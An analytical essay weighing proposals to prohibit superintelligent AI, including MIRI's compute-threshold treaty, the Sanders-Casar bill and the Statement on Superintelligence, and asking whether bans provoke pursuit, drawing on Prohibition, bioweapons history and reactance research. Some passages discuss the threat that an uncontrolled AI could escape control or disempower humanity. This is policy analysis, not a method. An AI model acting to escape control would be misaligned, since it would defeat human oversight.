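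Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Most put the chance below 10%. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, said 20% that year, and Amodei said 10–25%. These figures are personal judgements, and they don't all refer to the same event. Amodei was estimating the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could fall well short of extinction.

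Critics can also question the steps in between. A hostile system would need electricity, chips and factories, which people run, and it might face other AI systems working for its opponents. Society has usually handled dangerous technologies by building defences as the threats appeared. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper than any defence, with biological weapons as a possible example. Attackers may also be ahead for a time, even where defenders would eventually win. These are good reasons to doubt that society could adapt in time. The premise is only that catastrophe could happen, and the evidence for that is adequate, but it doesn't establish whether the chance is 1% or 90%.

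### From danger to a ban

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify restraint. They note that governments already take strict precautions against risks, such as those in the nuclear industry, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison leaves out the harm of waiting. A country that rejects a nuclear reactor can get its electricity elsewhere, but people who die during a long halt may have had no hope of a cure without superintelligence.

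The case for a short halt depends much less on counting future generations than the case for a very long one. If only people now alive count and superintelligence would prevent every death, a halt breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points for each year of delay. A halt that completely removed a 10% risk would therefore break even at about 13 years, and a longer one would lose more lives than it saved. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, the same halt would break even at about 27 years. MIRI's halt might last for decades, so on these assumptions it could be too long. If a trillion future lives also count, even a 50-year halt would have to lower the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points to break even.

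Scher and colleagues reject alternatives to a halt, such as licensing developers, pacing development, or putting it all into one international project, because a regulator or an international body wouldn't know how to control superintelligence either. They also oppose delaying a halt until the danger is closer, because developers can't reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains the next one. This argues for stopping early but not for any particular date, and stopping earlier means giving up more of AI's benefits.

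Many critics object mainly to one country stopping alone. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad", though he found parts of the American bill defensible. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said China was unlikely to follow if the US stopped. MIRI's researchers largely agree that acting alone would be a weak measure. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the US and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before another country did.

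The halt could also be hard to end. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for ending it is a research field with years of success in solving problems of control. But researchers would have to build that record on weak models, and Amodei's objection to an early pause was that researchers can learn only so much from them. If the hardest problems appear only in very capable systems, the condition could be impossible to meet, which would make the ban permanent in practice.

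### The argument from consent

The argument from consent is that superintelligence would change everyone's life, perhaps irreversibly, so people are entitled to a say in whether to build it, and a few companies are deciding without asking them. This argument doesn't depend on how dangerous superintelligence is. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, complains that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

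The institute asked Americans in a poll that it released with the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement, gives three results:

- 64% wanted superintelligence to wait "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable".
- 73% supported "robust regulation" of AI.
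- 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development".

These are the announcement's summaries of the answers, not the questions themselves. The wording matters because it is easy to agree that something should wait until it is safe. Support might have been lower if the question had also mentioned delayed medical treatments or a Chinese lead. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That number includes everyone who didn't choose unregulated development, including people who want only modest rules and any who had no opinion. The more relevant figure is the 64% who favored waiting, which is still a clear majority.

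A critic can reply that nobody held a vote on the internet, and that voters elect governments to make such choices. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", though he seems to have meant AI in general. A poll in one country also can't give or refuse consent for the world. These are reasons to want a better procedure than a poll, but they don't give companies permission in the meantime. A public eager for the benefits could also consent to something reckless, which may be why the Statement asks for scientific agreement as well as public support.

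### What three texts would forbid

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support. The first signatories included the modern AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Politically, they ranged from Steve Bannon on the American right to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, on the left. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of 2025.

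The Statement's brevity helped make this breadth possible. According to Hardin, the actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to reach superintelligence, while Bengio discussed what would be necessary "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus, how much public support counts as strong, or which activities would have to stop. The announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, without requiring a wide margin.

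MIRI's draft agreement supplies the missing detail. It would set up a coalition led by the US and China, each with a veto over its decisions. Its main limits apply to training, and it measures them in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in person, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.
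- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal, though people could keep using them.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the maximum. Scher and colleagues set it there partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

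To enforce the limits, governments would track chips. Within 120 days, they would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities open to inspectors. Smaller clusters could stay outside, but a secret training run on one would be very slow. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

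The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 of today's chips after about two and a half years, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. The agreement would therefore prohibit research that advances the most capable general models or helps people evade inspection. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues believe that at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

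They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that building superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history, which would be worse. But building superintelligence is only one alternative to their agreement, and a critic who favours ordinary regulation doesn't have to defend it. They also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist, and suggest reaching the agreement in stages, beginning with measures to build trust.

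Unlike the other two texts, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill, would make superintelligence permanently illegal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. The sponsors' release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

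The bill would also pause the development of "advanced AI" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The release doesn't specify how much compute would make a system advanced. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems after the pause. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. The US would also have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. This partly answers the complaint that the ban is unilateral, although the domestic ban would not depend on other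 countries agreeing.

The bill has not become law. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. According to Raus, the British MP Alex Sobel proposed similar legislation in September with support from the campaign group Control AI. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without the government's backing.

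### Banning something that doesn't exist yet

A law against superintelligence has to take effect before superintelligence exists, because if an uncontrolled system could disempower humanity, no court could enforce the law afterwards. The law therefore has to forbid systems or activities that might lead to superintelligence, and most of the difficulty in drafting it comes from choosing which ones to forbid.

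MIRI's draft uses compute as a stand-in for capability. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They compare this to the 1974 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit avoids arguments over interpretation, but the comparison isn't exact. A bomb's yield is a large part of what makes it dangerous, whereas a large training run may produce a harmless model for a narrow purpose and a small one may produce something dangerous.

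The American bill instead lists dangerous traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. When they introduced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can already do both, so by their own description it would outlaw existing products. Supporters may intend this, since they want to stop AI from building its successors, but it makes the bill much broader than its title suggests.

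Reason also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done, and that it covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Laws against possessing nuclear material or explosives also apply before any harm occurs, so the first objection isn't decisive. The second is more serious, because an AI developer might go to prison for ignoring a risk that a model would acquire a vaguely defined trait, whereas a nuclear engineer knows which material is forbidden.

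The definition of superintelligence also changed. Sanders and Casar's early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, Brockman would have come close to admitting, in his remark about Astra, that OpenAI had just released an illegal superintelligence. The version at introduction requires a system to exceed humans across most domains, which is narrower but still doesn't require a wide margin.

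The three texts would apply differently to the same training run. Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model from scratch with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 20,000 H100s for about six weeks. It expects the model to do most of its AI researchers' work, but not to be superintelligent.

A law that copied the Statement would probably allow the run, since the company isn't trying to build superintelligence this time. A prosecutor could argue that the model is a step towards superintelligence, but the law wouldn't prohibit such steps. If the model turned out to be far more capable than expected, the company would have broken the law without knowing it, and it would be too late for anyone to prevent it.

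MIRI's draft agreement would make the run illegal because it would use 30 times the maximum compute. The company's expectations would make no difference, since anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would also know about the chips and could stop the run before it began.

The American bill would stop the company during the pause if the model counted as advanced AI. Once the new department had written its rules, the company could apply for review, but a model that could automate AI research would have a forbidden trait. The company might not know for certain that its model had this trait until the model was at least partly trained, and by then the company would already possess an illegal system.

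Now suppose that a new method lets the company train the same model with only 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The Statement and the list of traits in the American bill would apply as before, because the model's abilities haven't changed. The run would fall just below the absolute limit in MIRI's agreement, but it would still need the inspectors' approval, and they would have to refuse because the new method wouldn't be on the approved list. The research that produced the method would probably have been illegal too. Without its restrictions on research, the agreement would weaken with every improvement in algorithms.

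In a November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark on the podcast *Doom Debates*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, objected that superintelligence is too vague a concept to ban. He argued that a law broad enough to stop it would also stop useful systems that nobody has reason to fear. Tegmark replied that regulators don't need a perfect definition. A drug company has to satisfy independent experts that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it, and he wanted AI companies to meet the same kind of standard. Under his proposal, a company that couldn't make a convincing safety case for its system would not get approval, whether or not the system counted as superintelligence.

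Tegmark's reply answers part of Ball's objection, because putting the burden of proof on the developer means the government no longer has to identify superintelligence in advance. But someone still has to decide which systems need approval, and a low threshold would catch many harmless ones, as Ball feared. Approval might also have to come earlier than it does for drugs. A drug company can make a new compound and test it in small, controlled trials before asking to sell it. If training alone could create a system that escapes control, an AI company would need permission before training, when it has the least evidence about what the system will do.

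## What it means for a prohibition to provoke pursuit

Even a ban that covered exactly the right systems would be a mistake if it made enough people work harder on building them. A ban provokes pursuit when an actor (a person, a company or a state) puts more effort into the banned technology than it would have without the ban. Effort can mean money, staff, equipment or anything else that brings the technology closer.

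Comparing an actor's effort before and after a ban isn't enough to tell whether the ban provoked pursuit, because nobody can observe what the actor would have done without it. Suppose a laboratory spent 100 last year and spends 150 this year, under a new ban. If it would have spent 120 without the ban, the ban provoked 30 of extra spending. If it would have spent 200, the ban reduced its spending by 50, even though it spent more than last year.

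### Other ways a ban can fail

Most failures of a ban involve no provocation. A laboratory that ignores the law and carries on as planned is breaking the ban, but it isn't trying any harder because of it. Similarly, people often warn that China would carry on through an American halt, which is different from warning that the halt would make China try harder.

Work can also move to a place, an actor or a method that the ban doesn't cover, which is called displacement. A company might move its research abroad, for example, and lose the staff who won't emigrate. Or it might continue the research in secret (concealment), which makes it harder to recruit people, buy equipment and learn from outsiders. Total effort can fall in all of these cases.

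Displacement is easy to mistake for an increase in total effort if one counts only the laboratories that grew. Suppose a foreign laboratory hires ten researchers whom the ban put out of work. By the definition above, the ban provoked that laboratory's extra effort, but the total has not grown, because those ten people were already doing the same work elsewhere.

A ban can do harm without provoking anyone to pursue the banned technology. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts, for example, that alignment research would stall during a pause and that plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy. Both could happen even if everyone worked less on AI.

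*Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988), an economist's lecture on the standard arguments against reform, distinguishes the claim that a measure is futile, meaning it changes nothing that matters, from the claim that it is perverse, meaning it produces the opposite of what was intended. The strong form of the provocation claim is that a ban would be perverse. The argument that somebody will build superintelligence anyway is closer to a claim of futility, and the two are hard to combine, as Hirschman notes of such arguments generally. If developers would go at full speed with or without a ban, a ban could not provoke them to work harder.

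### Five mechanisms

A ban could lead someone to try harder in at least five ways:

- Reactance is the motivation to recover a freedom that a person feels is threatened or has been taken away. A teenager with no interest in a film may want to see it once a parent forbids it.
- A ban can be a signal that the forbidden thing is valuable. Shiro Ishii, the army surgeon behind Japan's biological weapons programme, argued that such weapons must have potential, or why would the Geneva Protocol of 1925 have prohibited them?
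- An actor may fear being defenceless if others cheat. Britain set up a committee on microbiological warfare in 1936 after intelligence reports that Germany was developing such weapons.
- Cutting off supplies can lead to forced self-reliance. A country that can no longer buy advanced chips may pay its own companies to make them.
- People may rush to finish before a ban takes effect. A landowner who expects a law against felling old trees next year may fell them this winter.

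The historical examples come from Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, and the Japanese one is the clearer case of provocation. A report on the Protocol by Japan's delegation inspired Ishii to lobby for a programme, so the ban seems to have made him try harder. It is less clear that the ban was decisive for the army. Ishii also studied what other countries were doing and concluded that Japan risked falling behind, an argument he could have made without the Protocol. Reports of German weapons would likewise have alarmed the British government even without a ban. Such fear counts as provocation only if the ban adds to it, perhaps by driving a rival's work into secrecy so that governments imagine the worst.

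The mechanisms also apply in different circumstances. A ban can signal value only to people who didn't already know the thing was valuable, so that signal should matter less for a technology whose makers regularly advertise its power. Forced self-reliance requires somebody to withhold supplies, which a ban on an activity needn't involve. Reactance is a feeling that psychologists have studied in individuals. It could influence a state through its leaders or voters, but a government's decisions also depend on budgets and advisers.

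Rushing is different again because it changes when the work happens. Because of the law, the landowner fells more trees this winter and fewer in every later year. Someone who measured only this winter would conclude that the law had failed, even if it saved most of the forest over the next 20 years. But if people rush to finish a dangerous technology that others can copy, a drop in effort afterward may come too late.

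### The net effect

A ban can reduce total effort on a dangerous technology even when it provokes some programmes to expand. If ten programmes each spend 100 a year, and a ban ends eight of them but leads the other two to raise their spending to 150 each, total spending falls from 1,000 to 300. News coverage would still focus on the two growing programmes, because there would be little to report about the eight that closed.

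The actors who defy a ban may be the most reckless, so danger may fall less than effort does. Suppose the two survivors are three times as dangerous per unit of effort as the eight that closed. Before the ban, the eight contributed 800 units of danger and the two contributed 600, for a total of 1,400. Afterwards, the two put in 300 units of effort between them, which makes 900 units of danger. Danger has still fallen by more than a third, and it would rise only if each survivor put in more than about 233 units of effort.

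In general, if the survivors are k times as dangerous per unit, danger rises when each spends more than 100 + 400/k:

| Danger per unit of survivors' effort (others = 1) | Danger before the ban | Danger after, at 150 each | Spending per survivor above which danger rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 900 | 233 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 150 |
| 20 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 120 |

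If the programmes that continue are dangerous enough, even modest provocation or weak compliance makes the ban harmful. Suppose the ban ended only five of ten programmes, and the other five each increased their effort from 100 units to 150. Total effort would still fall, from 1,000 to 750. But if those five were three times as dangerous per unit as the ones that ended, danger would rise from 2,000 to 2,250.

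The ban might also make the surviving programmes more dangerous even if they don't grow. A programme that goes into hiding may drop its safety checks or lose the outsiders who would have noticed a mistake. In the original example, two survivors spend 150 each. Total danger would pass its old level of 1,400 if secrecy raised their danger per unit of spending from 3 to about 4.7.

Total effort can also mislead when a single success is enough to cause the harm. Suppose a programme working alone needs 600 units of effort to finish. Without the ban, all ten programmes would spend 100 units a year and finish after six years. With it, the two survivors would each spend 150 and finish after four, so the technology would arrive sooner even though total effort had fallen by 70%. If the programmes had been building on one another's published results, the ban would probably delay the technology instead.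 For instance, a task that needed 6,000 units of shared effort would take six years at 1,000 units a year without the ban, and 20 years at 300 with it. Whether provocation brings the technology closer therefore depends partly on how much the survivors were learning from the programmes that closed.

### From provocation to "do not prohibit"

The argument against prohibition needs three premises:

1. When governments forbid a dangerous technology, some actors respond by trying harder to get it.
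2. Their extra effort outweighs the compliance of the rest.
3. No design of the ban avoids this.

So governments should not forbid it.

One good case is enough to establish the first premise, but critics of bans often offer such a case as if it also established the other two. In the example above, the two growing programmes prove the first premise, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the ban increased total effort. Establishing the second premise requires knowing what the other eight programmes did and how dangerous they were compared with the two.

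Hirschman doubts that a policy's side effects often outweigh its main effect. Compulsory seatbelts may cause some accidents by making some drivers careless, but they are quite unlikely to increase total deaths. He expects that "some positive margin survives" in most cases. He also thinks critics announce perverse effects far more often than they occur, partly because seeing a truth that ordinary reformers have missed is flattering. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), which revisits his argument, finds that evidence sometimes supports such objections but that they are often "evidence-free speculations".

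That is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't refute any particular claim of provocation. Part of Hirschman's reasoning also fits technology bans badly. He argues that policymaking is usually repetitive and incremental, so officials notice perverse tendencies and correct them. A government can adjust a seatbelt law after a bad year, but it may be unable to correct a ban that provokes a rival into building something nobody can later remove. One state's secret programme may also give another state a reason to start its own, whereas one driver's carelessness doesn't strengthen another's reasons to be careless.

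The third premise is the most ambitious, since a single workable design would refute it. Each mechanism suggests a possible remedy. Inspections could reduce the fear that others are cheating, continued trade in the equipment needed for permitted uses could reduce the pressure for self-reliance, and a freeze that took effect at once would leave no time to rush. Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for prohibition, takes this approach to superintelligence in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He says an American ban must come with an international policy to prevent and deter development elsewhere. His proposal would leave other AI development legal.

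These remedies can conflict. Equipment supplied for permitted uses may also serve forbidden ones, and inspections take time to negotiate, which gives everyone advance notice of a ban. An opponent could fairly replace the third premise with a weaker one, that no ban governments are likely to adopt would avoid the problem. This premise is easier to defend, but it counts only against the bans now proposed and leaves open whether governments should work towards a better one.

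### Why the claim is hard to test

Governments seldom forbid things that nobody wants, so people will eagerly pursue many prohibited things, whether or not the prohibitions made them more eager. Similarly, if governments ban a technology when interest in it is growing, pursuit will often keep growing after the ban for the same reasons as before.

A prohibition's failures are also easier to see than its successes, because people rarely notice purchases that don't happen. During national Prohibition in the US, which began in 1920, people violated the ban on alcohol "massively and openly", according to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, with speakeasies, bootleggers and rum runners. Yet Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60–70%. They had to infer this from statistics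 on deaths, mental health and crime. Someone who began counting after the initial fall would have seen consumption roughly double under the ban, and might have blamed the ban.

When a prohibition on weapons works, its success can be almost invisible. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, though sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way. States that depend heavily on the US have the most to lose, so they don't start. The states that do start, and end up under sanctions, are insulated from outside pressure. A study of only sanctioned states will therefore find defiance nearly everywhere, because it leaves out the states that were deterred. An ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book makes the same point about method, that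 the effect of sanctions is very hard to observe because leaders anticipate them when deciding whether to pursue a bomb.

A trend that began before a ban can make the ban look more or less effective than it was. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) finds that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10–20%. But cirrhosis was already declining before 1920, and Dills and Miron think influences other than alcohol policy were probably substantial. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit Prohibition with some of that decline. For a technology that is advancing quickly, the same comparison would make a ban look worse than it was, since efforts to develop the technology would probably have increased without the ban.

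Even a good estimate of the net effect doesn't show how it came about. Using a different method, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it, once other influences are taken into account. One explanation is a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which the ban made people want alcohol more. But drinkers may have been willing to pay higher prices, or black-market sellers may have avoided taxes and regulations so cheaply that prices hardly rose. Miron finds some support in the data for the explanation about sellers. If that is right, Prohibition did little to reduce drinking, but not because it made people want alcohol more.

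### What would count as good evidence

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. Provocation would be clearest if an actor whose effort had been steady for years suddenly increased it soon after an unexpected ban. An increase that began before anyone had proposed the ban can't be a response to it. Many cases fall between these two, because most bans follow long public negotiations and people can react to a ban they expect.

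A comparison group helps separate a ban's effects from those of other changes at the time. Some American states banned alcohol before the whole country did, so Dills and Miron compared states under different laws and found that the state bans had a minimal effect on cirrhosis. That finding doesn't necessarily apply to a national ban, since drinkers in a dry state could cross into a wet one. A worldwide ban is even harder to study because there is no country without the ban to compare against. Researchers would have to compare the banned technology with a similar one that stayed legal, and technologies usually differ more than neighbouring states do.

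Decision-makers' records, especially private papers written at the time, can show why they acted. Records can also overturn a familiar story. Most local accounts of a 1936 land reform in Colombia said it had backfired because landowners ejected the tenants it was supposed to help. Hirschman went through the historical record and became certain that these accounts had defamed the law, which had accomplished various useful things.

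Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) reports that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty banning such weapons was signed. They knew the treaty was coming, so the timing alone can't settle whether it influenced them. American agents had also sent false messages that the US was secretly continuing its own programme. Leitenberg concludes, partly from interviews with former officials, that these messages did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the messages, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that an earlier book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested the messages may have led to a massive expansion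 of work on anthrax. Both accounts could be true if the messages increased work on anthrax without causing the wider violation. Papers from 1971 would be much better evidence than the later files or officials' memories, but they are missing.

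## How people respond to being forbidden something

Psychologists can forbid something to one group of people, leave a similar group alone, and see which group wants it more, which historians of weapons programmes can't do. These experiments test reactance, which is only one of the ways a ban might provoke pursuit. Most of the experiments record what people feel or say they will do, so they are better evidence that bans annoy people than that bans make people try harder.

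### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research since then, divides the theory into four steps: a person has a freedom, something threatens or removes it, the person becomes motivated to get it back (this motivation is reactance), and the person tries to do so. The theory defines a freedom as something that people know about and feel able to do, so a law against holidays on Mars should arouse no reactance in people who never expected to go.

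Reactance grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat, according to Steindl, Jonas and colleagues in *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015). Brehm also expected it to be stronger when nothing else could meet the same need, though few researchers have tested this. A good reason for the restriction seems to delay the reaction without preventing it. In one set of experiments, people imagined being refused a viewing of a flat they might want to rent. Their heart rate rose at once if the refusal seemed unjustified, and later if it came with reasons.

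People can try to restore a freedom in several ways, most directly by doing the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which underage college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also encourage others to break the rule, or become hostile to whoever made it. Or they may only change their opinions, valuing the forbidden thing more or its permitted substitute less. Reactance can therefore be strong without anyone pursuing the forbidden thing harder. It can also fade, because people tend to be most motivated to recover a freedom when doing so looks moderately difficult, and less motivated when it looks impossible.

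### The Miami detergent ban

On January 1, 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of cleaning products containing phosphates, to reduce water pollution. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, used the ban to test Brehm's theory outside the laboratory. Seven to nine weeks after the ban took effect, interviewers questioned 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. To make the groups similar, Mazis chose white, English-speaking mothers with middle incomes who had mainly used phosphate detergents in the previous six months. Each woman rated her usual phosphate detergent on seven qualities, using an 11-point scale from "poor" to "absolutely perfect". The Miami women also rated the phosphate-free detergents they now had to use.

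| Quality | Phosphate detergent, Miami | Phosphate detergent, Tampa | Phosphate-free, Miami women who changed brand | Phosphate-free, Miami women who kept their brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteness | 8.68 | 8.27 | 7.07 | 7.87 |
| Freshness | 8.77 | 7.87 | 7.11 | 7.85 |
| Cleans in cold water | 8.52 | 7.47 | 6.36 | 7.61 |
| Brightness | 8.31 | 7.84 | 6.30 | 7.43 |
| Stain removal | 8.00 | 6.96 | 6.14 | 7.41 |
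| Pours easily | 9.45 | 9.07 | 8.45 | 9.17 |
| Gentleness | 8.81 | 8.71 | 7.23 | 8.04 |
| Average | 8.65 | 8.03 | 6.95 | 7.91 |

The Miami women rated phosphate detergent higher than the Tampa women did on every quality, by about 0.6 points on average. This difference is modest, a little under half a standard deviation, but larger than chance would usually produce. The Miami women were also less supportive of legal restrictions on phosphate detergents. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement), their average response was 2.76, compared with 2.20 in Tampa, so on average they still leaned slightly towards restrictions.

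A second comparison, among the Miami women alone, complicates the reactance explanation. One large manufacturer quickly removed the phosphates from all its brands, so 23 of the women could go on buying the same brand. Another 44 had to change because their manufacturers took months to do the same. (The other nine gave incomplete answers.) The women who had to change brand had lost more freedom, so reactance should have made the forbidden detergent more attractive to them than to the others. But both groups rated it almost identically, at 8.64 and 8.66. The women who changed brand rated the permitted, phosphate-free detergent about a point lower, and were more likely to say that it cost more to use (71% against 30%). Mazis concluded that people had mainly turned against the alternative that the law forced on them.

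Mazis suggests that the women already liked phosphate detergent so much that their ratings had little room to rise. This can't be the whole explanation, because their average of 8.65 was still more than two points below the maximum. In the second comparison, women who lost more did not want the old product more, although Brehm's theory predicts that they would. The ban may still have increased the forbidden detergent's appeal, since both Miami groups rated it above the Tampa average.

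Gaps in the study also make either comparison hard to interpret. Mazis interviewed nobody before the ban, so the Miami women may always have thought more highly of their detergent. They had also spent weeks using a product that may have been worse, and that alone could have made them appreciate the old one. Someone who has to buy an unfamiliar brand may also distrust it without feeling any loss of freedom. Mazis argues against this last possibility only indirectly, by noting that the women's ratings didn't differ significantly between phosphate-free brands.

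Some households broke the law by smuggling phosphate detergent in from surrounding counties, or by continuing to use large amounts they had bought before January. Mazis didn't report how many there were, and made no predictions about them because they may have been especially fond of phosphates before the ban. Smuggling detergent took more effort than buying it had before, and hoarding meant buying it earlier, but neither group necessarily used more of it. If only a few households did this, phosphate use in Miami could still have fallen a lot.

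### Certainty and timing

People resist some restrictions, but they often persuade themselves that something they can't change is for the best, which psychologists call rationalisation. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that the response depends on whether people think the restriction is certain.

In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and students who thought it uncertain viewed them less favourably, though the second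 difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Both differences were clearer among frequent drivers, with standardised effects of 0.41 and −0.40. Students who seldom drove showed neither response.

The second experiment asked 258 US residents how much it mattered to them to be able to use a phone while driving. Some had read about a ban that was certain, very likely or somewhat likely, and others about no ban. Compared with people who had read about no ban, those who expected a certain ban said that using a phone mattered less to them, and those who expected an uncertain ban said it mattered more. "Very likely" provoked about as much resistance as "somewhat likely", so even a small chance of escaping the ban was apparently enough to provoke it. When participants read the same material about India, the ban's certainty made no significant difference, which makes it less likely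 that they had inferred that a certain ban was a sensible one.

The experiments were small, with only about 32 people in each group of the second, and they tested only one kind of uncertainty, whether officials would pass the law. Laurin and colleagues also count a restriction as uncertain if it is temporary, has exceptions, is hard to enforce, or might be repealed. By this definition, a conditional prohibition on superintelligence should provoke more resistance than a permanent one, because it could end. That is a guess, since they didn't test a temporary ban, and people who expect to get a freedom back might be more willing to wait for it.

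People also seem to resist measures more when governments are planning them than once they are in place. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) found this using survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 more. According to *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (British Psychological Society, 2025), the survey covered attitudes to workplace smoking bans in Europe in 2005 and 2006. People opposed the bans more in countries that planned to introduce one in the coming year. In places such as Belgium and Scotland, which introduced bans around that time, opposition then dropped considerably.

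In experiments described by Becker (2025) in a press release from the Technical University of Munich, people imagined a measure that half were told was coming and half were told had been in force for a year. The first group was angrier at the government. One experiment asked 719 people about a 30% tax on cars, alcohol or meat, and others used vaccine mandates and speed limits. Another, in which 600 people imagined a ban on driving to work, suggests a reason for the anger. People thought more about what they would lose before the ban, and more about the benefits to society once it was in place. In a further experiment with 622 people, explaining those benefits in advance reduced their anger.

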